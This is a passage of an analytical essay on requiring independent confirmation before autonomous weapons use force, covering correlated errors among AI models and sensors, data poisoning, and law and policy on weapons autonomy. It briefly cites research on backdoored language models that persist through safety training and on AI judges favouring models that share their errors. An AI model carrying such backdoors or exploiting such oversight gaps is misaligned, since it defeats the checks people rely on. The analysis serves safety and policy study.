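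Models from different suppliers can make the same errors. Kim and colleagues ran models on the same questions and found that one from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both failed. They knew of no public statement linking the two, so a military buyer who relied on supplier declarations could miss such a pair.

More accurate models also shared more errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that allows for accuracy. It builds on error consistency, which is

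κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Here two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each 90% accurate would agree 82% of the time if their errors were independent. If they agree 91% of the time instead, κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.5. For two equally accurate models, κ equals the correlation of their errors.

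Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to include the models' output probabilities. The refinement matters less when the only decision is whether to fire, because both checks may approve the shot even if one mistakes an ambulance for a drone and the other mistakes it for a missile.

One study sorted 130 models by accuracy into five bands and compared each model with other developers' models in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of this increase, and using a different architecture may not be enough to prevent it. The evidence is correlational, and wrong answer keys could account for part of it, because two good models that both give the true answer appear to share a mistake when the official answer is wrong. The coding agents that wrote launch-interceptor programs followed a similar pattern.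 Their programs failed less often than the students' programs but more often together.

Goel and colleagues also had models judge other models' answers, which is closer to confirmation. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for the judged models' accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model correct on 71% of questions and a Llama model correct on 67%, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. A target-recognition model that reviews another model's labels could likewise favour one that makes similar mistakes.

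The rule for combining models' answers also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models failing a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Under a unanimity rule, a wrong answer could therefore get through on at most 1.6% of questions, but a single mistaken model would block a right one. Adding models does not necessarily eliminate the questions that all of them get wrong. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions.

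### Using different sensors

Research on self-driving cars provides direct measurements for cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on street scenes. For each of 187,544 objects that people had labelled, they recorded whether each detector found it. The third and fifth columns below are calculated from their percentages.

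| Objects | Camera misses / lidar misses | Both would miss if independent | Both miss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54% / 40% | 21% | 31% | 1.5 |
| Cars | 43% / 28% | 12% | 23% | 1.9 |
| Pedestrians | 58% / 51% | 29% | 37% | 1.3 |
| Within 10 metres | 19% / 16% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 1.8 |
| Beyond 50 metres | 77% / 62% | 48% | 58% | 1.2 |

The ratios look low partly because misses were common. If the camera misses 54% of objects, the ratio cannot exceed 1.9 even if every miss by one detector is a miss by both. The correlation, which is more informative, is about 0.4 for all objects, 0.16 within 10 metres and 0.5 beyond 50 metres. The detectors were therefore least independent at long range, where the ratio was lowest.

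A correlation of 0.4 is lower than the 0.58 to 0.74 that Gottschalk and colleagues measured for networks given the same images, which suggests that separate sensors help, although the tasks were very different. In a closer comparison, they gave five networks views of the same three-dimensional digit from different angles, and the average correlation was about 0.25. All five networks still failed together on about 3% of digits, compared with roughly 0.1% if their errors had been independent.

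How much a second sensor adds depends on the object. The camera found and the lidar missed 17% of traffic cones but only 3% of trucks, because lidar returns few points from small objects. Cao and colleagues cannot tell which joint misses came from limits common to both sensors, such as a bus hiding a cyclist, and which came from gaps in what the detectors learned. They measured misses but not false labels, and they leave radar and thermal sensors for later work. Joint misses would still matter for a weapon that had to confirm that no civilians were near its target, since 37% of the pedestrians were missed by both detectors.

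Some faults affect several sensors at once. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), independence is a reasonable assumption when low sun blinds a camera but leaves the radar working. The assumption can fail when the sensors lose their alignment, because each one still appears healthy while the positions they give for the same object no longer match. It can also fail when bad weather combines with wear, since the result may look like ordinary clutter. The argument rests on a classification of faults, not on measured rates of joint failure.

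Two sensors also aren't two checks if one model uses both. *Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions* (2021) describes a camera and lidar detector that tended to keep working without the camera but failed without the lidar, probably because it used lidar to locate possible objects and the camera only to refine the result. If the lidar data had indicated the wrong locations, the camera could not have corrected the error.

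*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) proposes keeping the channels separate, so that a car could drive safely on cameras alone or on radar and lidar alone. This is closer to independent confirmation, but the expected benefit assumes that the two channels fail independently, which Cao and colleagues' figures suggest is too optimistic. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving the correlation low enough to justify multiplying the channels' failure rates could take about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

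### Deliberate deception and poisoned data

None of these measurements used cases chosen to cause errors. An enemy would look for cases that both recognisers get wrong, so a ratio measured on ordinary scenes may be a poor guide to the ratio on a battlefield.

Researchers have repeatedly found that an input designed to mislead one model often misleads another that the input's designers never examined. Ghanem lists this among the effects of common ancestry, such as a shared base model or teacher model. Keeping a recogniser secret therefore does not fully protect it if it was built on public pretrained weights. Li and colleagues cite research in which groups of diverse models resisted such inputs better, so using varied models is still worthwhile.

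Separate sensors make deception harder because an object has to mislead two kinds of physical measurement at once. But in published tests on driving systems, some physical objects have misled a camera and a lidar together. Those results came from particular models and conditions, so they don't establish how often such objects would deceive radar and infrared in the field.

Someone could also tamper with the training data, and if two suppliers use the same public collection, the change would reach both models. Ghanem cites studies in which a small amount of altered material steered a model's later output, and another that concluded that tampering with very large public datasets is practical at modest cost. In a preprint he cites, a language model trained to misbehave in certain circumstances continued to do so after further safety training. Fine-tuning on a supplier's own clean images might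 therefore not remove such a fault.

None of those studies shows that anyone has corrupted a military recogniser, but they support using a second training set that a different organisation collects and controls. A shared test set needs the same care, because tampering with it could hide the fault in both models.

### Written rules and human eyes

A rule-based check does not learn from examples, so it shares no training images with the target-recognition model. Ghanem argues that rule-based tools avoid the blind spots of learned models for the kinds of fault the rules cover. The drone's rule might forbid a strike unless radar had tracked a rocket rising from the target's location within the past ten minutes. A drilling rig would almost never pass this check, however much it looked like a launcher, but the drone also could not strike any launcher that had not yet fired.

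Ghanem did not measure this advantage for target recognition, and rules can also be wrong. A returning Tornado, for example, met the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. A rule that takes its inputs from a recogniser, such as "fire only at vehicles labelled as launchers", repeats the recogniser's errors.

People also learn from examples, but not the same ones as target recognisers. *LAION-C* (2025) tested vision models on kinds of image unlike their training data and found an error consistency of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people. If a person and a recogniser each erred on 10% of images, those values would make joint errors about 2.4 to 5 times as common as they would be if the errors were independent. At the same error rate, the correlations between Gottschalk and colleagues' networks would make joint errors 6 to 8 times as common. The comparison is rough because the two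 studies used different images, but it supports the view that people and machines make partly different mistakes.

The advantage depends on what the operator has seen before. An operator who grew up near farms with their own wells would probably recognise the drilling rig in either picture, but one who had trained only on the army's recordings from the test range might also mistake it for a launcher.

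## What the law and military policy require today

No treaty or published military policy now in force appears to require that an independent second check agree before an autonomous weapon uses force. The law of war obliges attackers to verify their targets, and US policy calls for human judgement, but neither requires that the confirming evidence come from a separate source or that the person who examines it be able to block the attack. The fuze standards come closer to requiring independent confirmation, but they protect people near the gun rather than those near the target.

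### The duty to verify targets

The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that they are not attacking civilians or civilian objects. Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the objective is not military, or that the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage.

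For the air-defence battery, the duty to verify falls first on the commander who enters the rules and switches the battery on. The duty to suspend applies later, when the air ambulance appears, but it depends on someone or something noticing the mistake. If nobody is watching and every later step uses the same radar data, the mistake never becomes apparent.

More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including Russia, China and Britain. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. The protocol therefore bound none of the three states at war when the missiles hit the school in Minab. Most lawyers regard the duty to take feasible precautions as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The United States accepts a version of that duty.

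### What counts as feasible

The usual definition of feasible precautions comes from another treaty, the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its protocol on incendiary weapons defines them as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, "including humanitarian and military considerations". Britain adopted nearly the same wording when it ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998. What is feasible therefore depends on the time, equipment and danger involved. A telephone call to an air-traffic controller may be feasible during the 160 seconds a drone takes to reach the airfield, but not during the 10 seconds a missile takes.

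This duty arguably includes independent confirmation because it requires commanders to do "everything" feasible. If the battery already has an infrared camera and there is time to use it, a commander can hardly claim to have done everything feasible without it. In 2000, a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the UN war-crimes prosecutor similarly reported that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and direct their forces to use the technical means available to identify targets. The measurements of shared errors strengthen this argument, because a second recogniser trained on the same images verifies very little. A commander who knows this and has a better source at hand should use it.

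However, the treaty leaves the method open. It doesn't specify a number of sources or require them to be independent. In its 1998 statement, Britain added that commanders have to base their decisions on the information "reasonably available to them at the relevant time". This suggests that they must consult the sources they have, but it doesn't require them to acquire more. One source is sometimes enough, as when a tank is firing at the soldiers who can see it. Armed forces often attack on evidence from a single sensor, and other states don't generally treat that as unlawful in itself.

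The objections seem stronger against a general rule than against a duty in particular cases. Article 57 can require a second source when one is available and there is time to consult it. But it doesn't give anyone the power to block an attack that the commander still believes is lawful.

The Yugoslavia committee also considered the mistaken strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. It recommended against a criminal investigation, partly because the aircrew had been given the wrong target and senior leaders had been given wrong information by another agency. This finding concerned individual crimes, and a state can still be responsible for a mistake when no individual is. But by the committee's reasoning, one bad record can give everyone who relied on it a reasonable defence, which leaves them little legal reason to check it against a second record.

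### When there is doubt

Article 50 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52 sets a similar presumption for objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as houses and schools. Neither article specifies how much doubt is enough. Britain declared in 1998 that the rule about persons applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that it doesn't override the commander's duty to protect his troops. The United States long denied that customary law contained such a presumption, but since July 2023 the Pentagon's Law of War Manual has instructed commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

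These presumptions don't help if the attacker has no doubt. A recogniser that labels the ambulance a drone with 99% confidence gives the commander no reason to hesitate. The image-recognition networks that Gottschalk and colleagues tested shared almost all of their most confident errors. A second check with separate inputs would turn some of these mistakes into visible disagreements. A lawyer could then argue that the battery must not fire until someone has resolved the disagreement.

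This is probably the best basis in existing law for a veto, but it works only where a second check already exists. It could discourage armed forces from installing one, because a battery with one sensor will produce fewer recorded doubts than a battery with two. The duty to verify is supposed to prevent that, but it requires only what is feasible.

### Directive 3000.09

The United States has the most detailed public policy on autonomous weapons. The current published version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, took effect on 25 January and replaced a 2012 version. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't require a person to approve each target. A commander can exercise that judgment beforehand by deciding where and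 when to activate the weapon and what to use it against.

The directive also requires realistic testing against opponents who adapt. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or request further input from the operator. This request resembles confirmation only slightly, because the weapon's own software must first detect that something is wrong. If the software assigned high confidence to a mistaken identification of an ambulance inside the permitted area, the weapon would not request input.

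Senior officials review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. At each review, the weapon needs approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. These officials can refuse to let a weapon enter service, but they can't stop a particular attack, because they judge a type of weapon, perhaps years before one encounters the ambulance. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews for urgent military need.

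The air-defence battery might not need this review. The directive exempts some weapons that defend a staffed base against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target equipment and an operator supervises them. Supervision means that a person can intervene in time to prevent unacceptable damage, whether or not that person has separate evidence.

According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision of the directive added a flowchart for officials and a working group to help them, but no major new limits on development. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that the Pentagon must tell Congress about changes to the directive. Some analysts think the directive's definitions are its weak point. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, wants to update them, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that a weapon system should include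 the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, even when a separate drone or missile delivers the force. The definition would affect any confirmation rule, because a rule that covered only the munition might not address an error made earlier by targeting software.

### The changes of 2026

In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets but did not release the new text. Bloomberg's reporters read it and described it in a June report carried by NDTV. The doctrine says that a human "in the loop" currently initiates actions, and it envisages a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

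When a person monitors the system, as in the Patriot's automatic mode, the attack goes ahead unless she stops it. A distracted or overloaded supervisor therefore becomes much more dangerous, even if her screen and formal authority are unchanged.

One passage in the doctrine suggests that AI may compare data from several platforms to corroborate what each has collected. This could be useful, especially if the platforms carry different kinds of sensor. But the passage only describes a possible use of AI, and a system that found a conflict would have no power to stop the attack. Targeting experts also suggested to Bloomberg that software could check targets against public sites such as Google Maps and refer anomalies to a person. This would be closer to an independent check than another search of the target list, because it would use evidence from outside the military's own databases.

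A Pentagon official, asked about the new doctrine, said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The official didn't define critical decisions. A Patriot battery in automatic mode selects and engages targets, although the Pentagon could reply that the battery's software is ordinary automation and not AI. Even if the statement is correct in every case, it doesn't cover what evidence the person deciding has.

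*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. That deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published an updated text. The memorandum calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", a definition that doesn't require anyone's agreement before the system acts.

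Other parts of the memorandum don't mention independence but could affect it. Agencies are to buy AI from several suppliers, which might make it easier to find two dissimilar checks. But they are also to set up joint exchanges of data and models and share AI technologies across missions where possible. If both checks on a weapon came from the same exchange, they might share the gaps that using several suppliers was meant to avoid.

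The memorandum also seeks to ensure that no company can disable or block the use of an AI system the military depends on. This rules out a second check in which a supplier holds the veto, but not one run by another part of the government. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the order followed a dispute in which the Pentagon took action against Anthropic for refusing to remove contractual safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

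US Senator Gallego wrote to the defence secretary a week after the memorandum, warning that a hasty update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Gallego, 2026). He also feared that an adversary might trick a poorly tested weapon into causing such an incident so that the host country would expel US forces. Such an adversary would look for a deception that defeated every check at once, which is a good reason to test the checks together.

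The Senate Armed Services Committee approved more detailed rules on 10 June in its draft of the annual defence bill. As Liang describes them, they would require human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. The Pentagon would also have to record the data and logic used to select targets, and log failures and near misses in a central repository. The draft does not appear to require a second check. Investigators could still use the records to find out how often two checks fail together, if the records list each check's answer separately. The House committee's version was less specific and deferred more to the Pentagon, and neither version was law when Liang wrote that summer.

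The Pentagon's independent testing office would judge whether weapons work in realistic conditions, but the administration proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. Testing for rare joint failures takes thousands of trials, so this cut could matter as much as the wording of the law.

### Britain and China

Britain's policy statement of June 2022, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It accepts that this could mean either supervising the weapon in real time or controlling it through limits set in advance. A commander could therefore satisfy the policy by entering height and speed limits for the battery in the morning, without anyone examining the ambulance.

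In a July 2022 paper for the UN talks, China proposed banning weapons that combine five features: they are lethal, no human intervenes at any stage, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn beyond what people expect. A weapon would presumably need all five to fall under the ban, so very few would. China called other autonomous weapons acceptable if a person could suspend them at any time. This condition lets the person stop an attack but doesn't give them separate evidence for deciding whether to do so.

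The table compares what these documents require. It leaves out secret rules of engagement, which may be stricter.

| Document | Second check before force | Separate inputs | Separate authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I (1977) | Only if feasible and needed to verify the target | Not specified | No veto, but attackers must stop if a mistake becomes apparent |
| Directive 3000.09 (January 2023) | No, though officials review most weapon types | Not specified | Officials can refuse to field the weapon |
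| US targeting doctrine (April 2026) | None reported | Comparison of several platforms suggested | None reported |
| Presidential memorandum (June 2026) | No | No | No, only corrective action |
| Senate committee's draft (June 2026) | None reported | None reported | Operators could intervene |
| British policy (June 2022) | No, advance limits can be enough | No | No |
| Chinese paper (July 2022) | No | No | A person must be able to suspend the weapon |

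### The text from the UN expert group

Members of the CCW have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. In 2023 they gave a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all members, three years to formulate the elements of a possible agreement. The group works by consensus, and its mandate left open whether the result would be legally binding.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target without intervention. This wording could cover a launcher and the separate computer that chooses its targets, much as CSIS recommends. However, the group recorded that no part of the text had reached consensus until all of it had. A May 2025 draft called for context-appropriate human judgement and control, along with limits on the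 types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. Such limits reduce the number of situations in which a weapon can make a mistake, but they don't provide independent confirmation of its decisions in the remaining situations.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair told a United Nations preparatory committee. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) says the 128 parties agreed on the basic elements for defining these weapons and their use. That is progress after many years, but states can agree on elements without agreeing to be bound by them. Turkey, for example, supported the report but attached its own understanding of the elements, according to a United Nations transcript.

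The CCW's Seventh Review Conference then met in Geneva and ended early on 21 November 2026. It gave the experts another two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

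### Who wants a treaty

Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters, about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. A single objection can block a decision under the CCW.

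Other counts of support measure different things. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. In November, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps interpret the law of war, referred to 163 states that had supported a UN General Assembly committee's resolution. Supporters could negotiate a treaty in the assembly, which votes by majority, or in a separate conference, as states did for landmines and cluster munitions. The states that build the most advanced weapons might refuse to join such a treaty.

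States that prefer to rely on existing law argue that the duties to distinguish, verify and suspend already apply to every weapon. They also worry that a treaty could ban systems that would make fewer mistakes than people. That concern deserves weight because people misidentified the Black Hawks, and the crew of the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner although the ship's combat system had correctly recorded that it was climbing. But existing law leaves each state to judge what was feasible for its own forces, usually on evidence it keeps secret. A specific rule would at least give outsiders a definite requirement to ask about.

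The ICRC wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricts all others. In a working paper for the experts' last session, the ICRC (2026) also recommended limiting targets to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks. This limit would exclude a house that is a military objective only because soldiers are using it. An autonomous weapon would then not have to determine how people are using a building, which is among the hardest things to verify.

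The limit wouldn't prevent the battery from misidentifying an object. An attack drone is a military objective by nature, so the battery could lawfully target drones and still hit the ambulance. Since 2021, the ICRC has also called for effective human supervision with timely intervention and deactivation. A supervisor would then have the authority to stop an attack, but might see no reason to do so if they had only the battery's own track to go on. The main proposals on both sides focus on human control and kinds of target, and largely don't address whether the evidence is independent.

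### The human as a fail-safe

Daniele Amoroso, a legal scholar, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, come close to addressing independent confirmation in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (2020). They argue that human control has three purposes: to act as a fail-safe that prevents a malfunction from leading to an attack on civilians or to excessive harm, to ensure that someone can be held responsible, and to ensure that a moral agent makes the decision to take a life.

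To serve these purposes, they favour strong control by default, with a person choosing the target, either alone or from a list that software suggests. States could agree to allow weaker control in some cases, such as defence against incoming missiles, where a person may only be able to veto the machine's choice.

In engineering, a fail-safe device returns to a safe state when it breaks. The brakes on many trains, for example, come on when the air pressure drops. Requiring a person to approve each attack is fail-safe in this sense, because the weapon holds fire if she is absent or loses contact, whereas if she has only a veto, the attack goes ahead. The default that Amoroso and Tamburrini recommend therefore provides separate authority, but their exceptions for missile defence weaken it when a person has the least time to decide.

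Their model doesn't expressly call for separate information. They want operators to understand the risk of automation bias and to receive comprehensible information about how the machine processes data and why it recommends an action. These explanations can expose a bad inference, such as one a recogniser based on a shadow. But an explanation drawn from a mistaken track can still make sense. If the radar has merged the ambulance's path with that of a real drone, the software can correctly report that the track began in enemy territory and moved at a drone's speed. The operator would need a camera, a flight plan or a call to the air-traffic controller to find out that the ambulance hadn't come from there.

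## What a confirmation requirement would have to say and what it would cost

The legislative proposal closest to a confirmation requirement comes from ARI, a US advocacy organisation. In a 2026 paper, ARI asked Congress to guarantee people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the delay if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt.

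ARI chose five seconds because people apparently need about three to form a minimal picture of a situation and gain little after about seven. One of the two studies it cites tested drivers of automated cars, so the figures may not apply to someone judging a radar track. A delay also gives the operator time but no evidence. According to the British inquiry, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, though ARI puts it at less than ten seconds. ARI calls the delay a precondition for oversight, not a guarantee of it. Its exemption for time-critical defence might also cover Patriot, the system whose accidents ARI uses to argue for the delay.

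### Six clauses

The following clauses are analysis. Nobody appears to have proposed them as a set, although several have precedents in fuze standards or published proposals.

1. Before the weapon uses force, two checks must each confirm that the particular object it is about to strike is a military target of a type the commander has authorised.
2. The checks may not use the same sensor, target record, recognition model or training images, and neither may receive the other's answer before giving its own. The developer must list everything else they share.
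3. Either check can refuse, and nobody can overrule a refusal during the engagement.
4. A confirmation lapses after a fixed time, or at once if the weapon loses the track, changes its aim point or loads new software.
5. A disagreement, a missing answer or a fault in either check counts as a refusal.
6. Only a named commander outside the unit that operates the weapon can suspend the rule, and only in advance, in writing, and for a stated place and period.

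The wording of the fact to be confirmed matters because two checks can agree while confirming different things. If the air ambulance approaches the airfield, the air-defence battery's radar may confirm that something is approaching and its camera may confirm that the object is an aircraft. Both are right, but neither has confirmed that it is an attack drone. The first clause also does not cover the separate question of who is standing next to the target. The dangerous error on that question is to overlook someone, so a sign of a civilian from either sensor should be enough to hold fire.

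Complete separation is impossible because both checks work in the same weather and may need the same satellite-navigation signal to determine where they are pointing. The second clause therefore bans the kinds of sharing most likely to cause joint errors and makes the developer declare the rest, so that someone can test it. ARI's proposal for "model cards" is a good starting point. Each supplier would have to document a model's training data and known gaps, the conditions in which testers have validated it, and the uses for which it is not certified. A confirmation rule would need such a document for the pair, because two accurate cards can describe the same gap. ARI also says that Maven's image recognition, trained mainly on data from Afghanistan, was of little use in Ukraine until its developers added satellite images from there. A pair's certificate should lapse when the weapon moves to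 a region that the pair's training images don't cover.

The fifth clause would change current practice most. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea, according to Janes. The crew made the decision, not an autonomous system, but the incident shows what happens when a lack of response is treated as permission to fire. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators found the IFF system and Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share data, had been failing for weeks. Operators who had just come on shift did not know the ship's IFF was faulty, according to The Washington Times (2025).

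Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a commentator's blog post, explains that the ship's missile system automatically queries a target before each shot and will not fire if it gets a valid friendly reply. IFF can therefore block a shot, but only when it works. A check under the fifth clause would have to report whether it is working, so that the crew can tell a dead receiver from an unanswered query.

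The sixth clause separates suspending the rule from overruling a refusal. ARI would give its waiver to operational commanders, who may be the people most eager to strike. At Minab, commanders reportedly approved strikes despite warnings that the records were old. Some uses may warrant no waiver. The Senate committee's draft defence bill, as Liang describes it, would categorically ban using AI or autonomy in deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. Lawmakers could also categorically ban weapons that attack people without confirmation.

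### The price of unanimity

Suppose each check recognises 95% of real threats and falsely confirms 1% of harmless objects. If the checks err independently, requiring both raises the share of threats missed from 5% to 9.75% (1 − 0.95 × 0.95) and lowers the share of harmless objects falsely confirmed from 1% to 0.01%. A battery that met 100 attack drones and 1,000 harmless aircraft would miss about five more drones than with a single check and falsely confirm about ten fewer aircraft.

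A two-out-of-three rule permits force when at least two of three checks confirm a threat. If each check errs independently with probability *p*, the majority errs with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) uses this formula for three versions of a program. If each check independently missed 5% of threats and falsely confirmed 1% of harmless objects, the majority would miss only 0.7% of threats and falsely confirm 0.03% of harmless objects.

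Correlation changes that. Suppose that in 40% of cases all the checks give the same answer, as if they were one check, and that in the other 60% they err independently. The correlation between any two checks is then 0.4, about the same as between the camera and lidar in Cao and colleagues' data on street scenes.

| Rule | Threats missed, independent | False confirmations, independent | Threats missed, correlated | False confirmations, correlated |
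|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 5% | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| Both of two | 9.75% | 0.01% | 7.9% | 0.41% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 0.03% | 2.4% | 0.42% |
| All of three | 14.3% | 0.0001% | 10.6% | 0.40% |

When all checks must agree, correlation reduces the number of missed threats because the checks tend to wrongly reject the same threats. But it makes false confirmations by two checks about 40 times as common. Every rule with more than one check then falsely confirms about 0.4% of harmless objects, so adding a third check of the same kind or changing how many must agree hardly helps.

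Most of the value of an independent check comes from its ability to veto a confirmation. If the buyer replaces the third check with one that is fully independent of the other two, the two-out-of-three figures in this model don't change, because the two similar checks can still outvote it. If the buyer instead requires the new check and one of the old ones to agree, false confirmations fall to 0.01%.

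The armed force could recover the missed threats by making each check less strict. Suppose each check recognises 97.5% of threats but falsely confirms 3% of harmless objects. If the checks are independent, the pair would miss 4.9% of threats, about the same as the original single check, and falsely confirm only 0.09% of harmless objects. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, however, the pair would falsely confirm 1.25%, which is worse than the original single check. Loosening the checks is therefore safe only after someone has measured how often both err together.

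False confirmations and mistaken refusals can also be correlated to different degrees. A good decoy could cause both checks to confirm wrongly at the same time, while their mistaken refusals stayed independent. The battery would then miss the full 9.75% of threats and still make many false confirmations.

### Three engagements

Ship defence leaves the least time for confirmation. Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, reports that the automatic Phalanx gun shot down a missile about 1.6 kilometres from the USS Gravely. At 1,100 kilometres an hour, roughly the speed Tollast gives for one type of Houthi cruise missile, it would have hit the ship about five seconds later. Task & Purpose reports that the crew of another warship, the USS Carney, had "literal seconds" to detect a missile and decide how to engage it.

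Those five seconds are only the end of the missile's flight, though. A radar 20 metres above the water could first detect a missile flying five metres above it at a distance of about 28 kilometres. At the same speed, that is 90 seconds before impact, which leaves time for an infrared camera, an IFF query and perhaps a person to contribute, if the crew notices the missile at once and has few others to deal with. In the last five seconds, only automatic checks are fast enough, and treating a missing answer as a refusal could lose the ship.

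A workable rule would probably need an exception. One sensor could be enough if an object was about to hit the ship and was flying lower than any friendly aircraft had reason to fly, provided that a friendly IFF reply still blocked the shot. This exception would accept some false confirmations to protect the crew. It shouldn't cover the ship's longer-range missiles, because there is often more time before firing them. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, and that word of possible friendly fire spread while the crew could still launch missiles. A person with that information needed a way to block the next launch.

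A loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds a target, has much more time to decide. If it can stay up for 30 minutes and the second check takes two, a refusal usually means only that it flies another circuit. It can apply the full unanimity rule, with a second sensor on board and evidence from an operator or another aircraft. Keeping the confirmation up to date is harder, because a munition that dives from three kilometres away at 50 metres a second takes a minute to arrive, and a truck or a pedestrian can move a long way in that time. Both checks should therefore keep running during the dive, with either able to turn the munition away.

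A planned strike on a fixed site usually leaves days for confirmation. A separate team can examine new images without seeing the target's label, and a refusal normally means a delay. If the team wrongly refused 5% of 1,000 genuine sites, 50 would need another look, which is a modest burden unless the enemy is about to move what is inside. The confirmation also has to cover the moment of impact. A missile that flies for an hour could hit a building that was empty at launch and full of pupils on arrival, so the team should check how people use the site at the time of day the missile would arrive.

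### Advance approval and lost signals

A commander who can't approve each attack can approve a class of attacks beforehand. Ghanem calls this an "action envelope" in his framework for software security. An accountable person decides what the machine may do at speed, and any other action needs approval or is unavailable. His envelopes are meant for actions that people can undo, such as blocking a network connection. A missile strike can't be undone, and Ghanem accepts that physical systems would need separate treatment.

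Advance approval can replace a person's decision at the moment of attack, but it shouldn't replace the second check. A commander may know at nine o'clock that no civil aircraft are within a zone 20 kilometres wide. An air ambulance flying at 200 kilometres an hour can cross that zone in six minutes, so by noon the commander can no longer rely on that knowledge. The approval should limit the area, the period, the types of target and the number of attacks, and two checks on board should still confirm each target.

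Jamming can remove one of those checks. In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, Burak Oktenli considers a munition that correctly loses permission to attack when its link and navigation fail. Then the link briefly returns, or a track is stable for a few seconds. If the software treats recovery as the reverse of failure, one good signal can restore full permission while the other evidence is still bad.

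Oktenli recommends that a weapon "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". It would lose permission as soon as a necessary condition failed, but regain it only after good evidence persisted, an independent source corroborated that evidence, or an operator gave fresh approval. He would also tie each permission to the evidence that justified it, so a new track or software version would cancel the old permission. Without such rules, a weapon whose readings hover around a threshold could switch repeatedly between "engage" and "hold".

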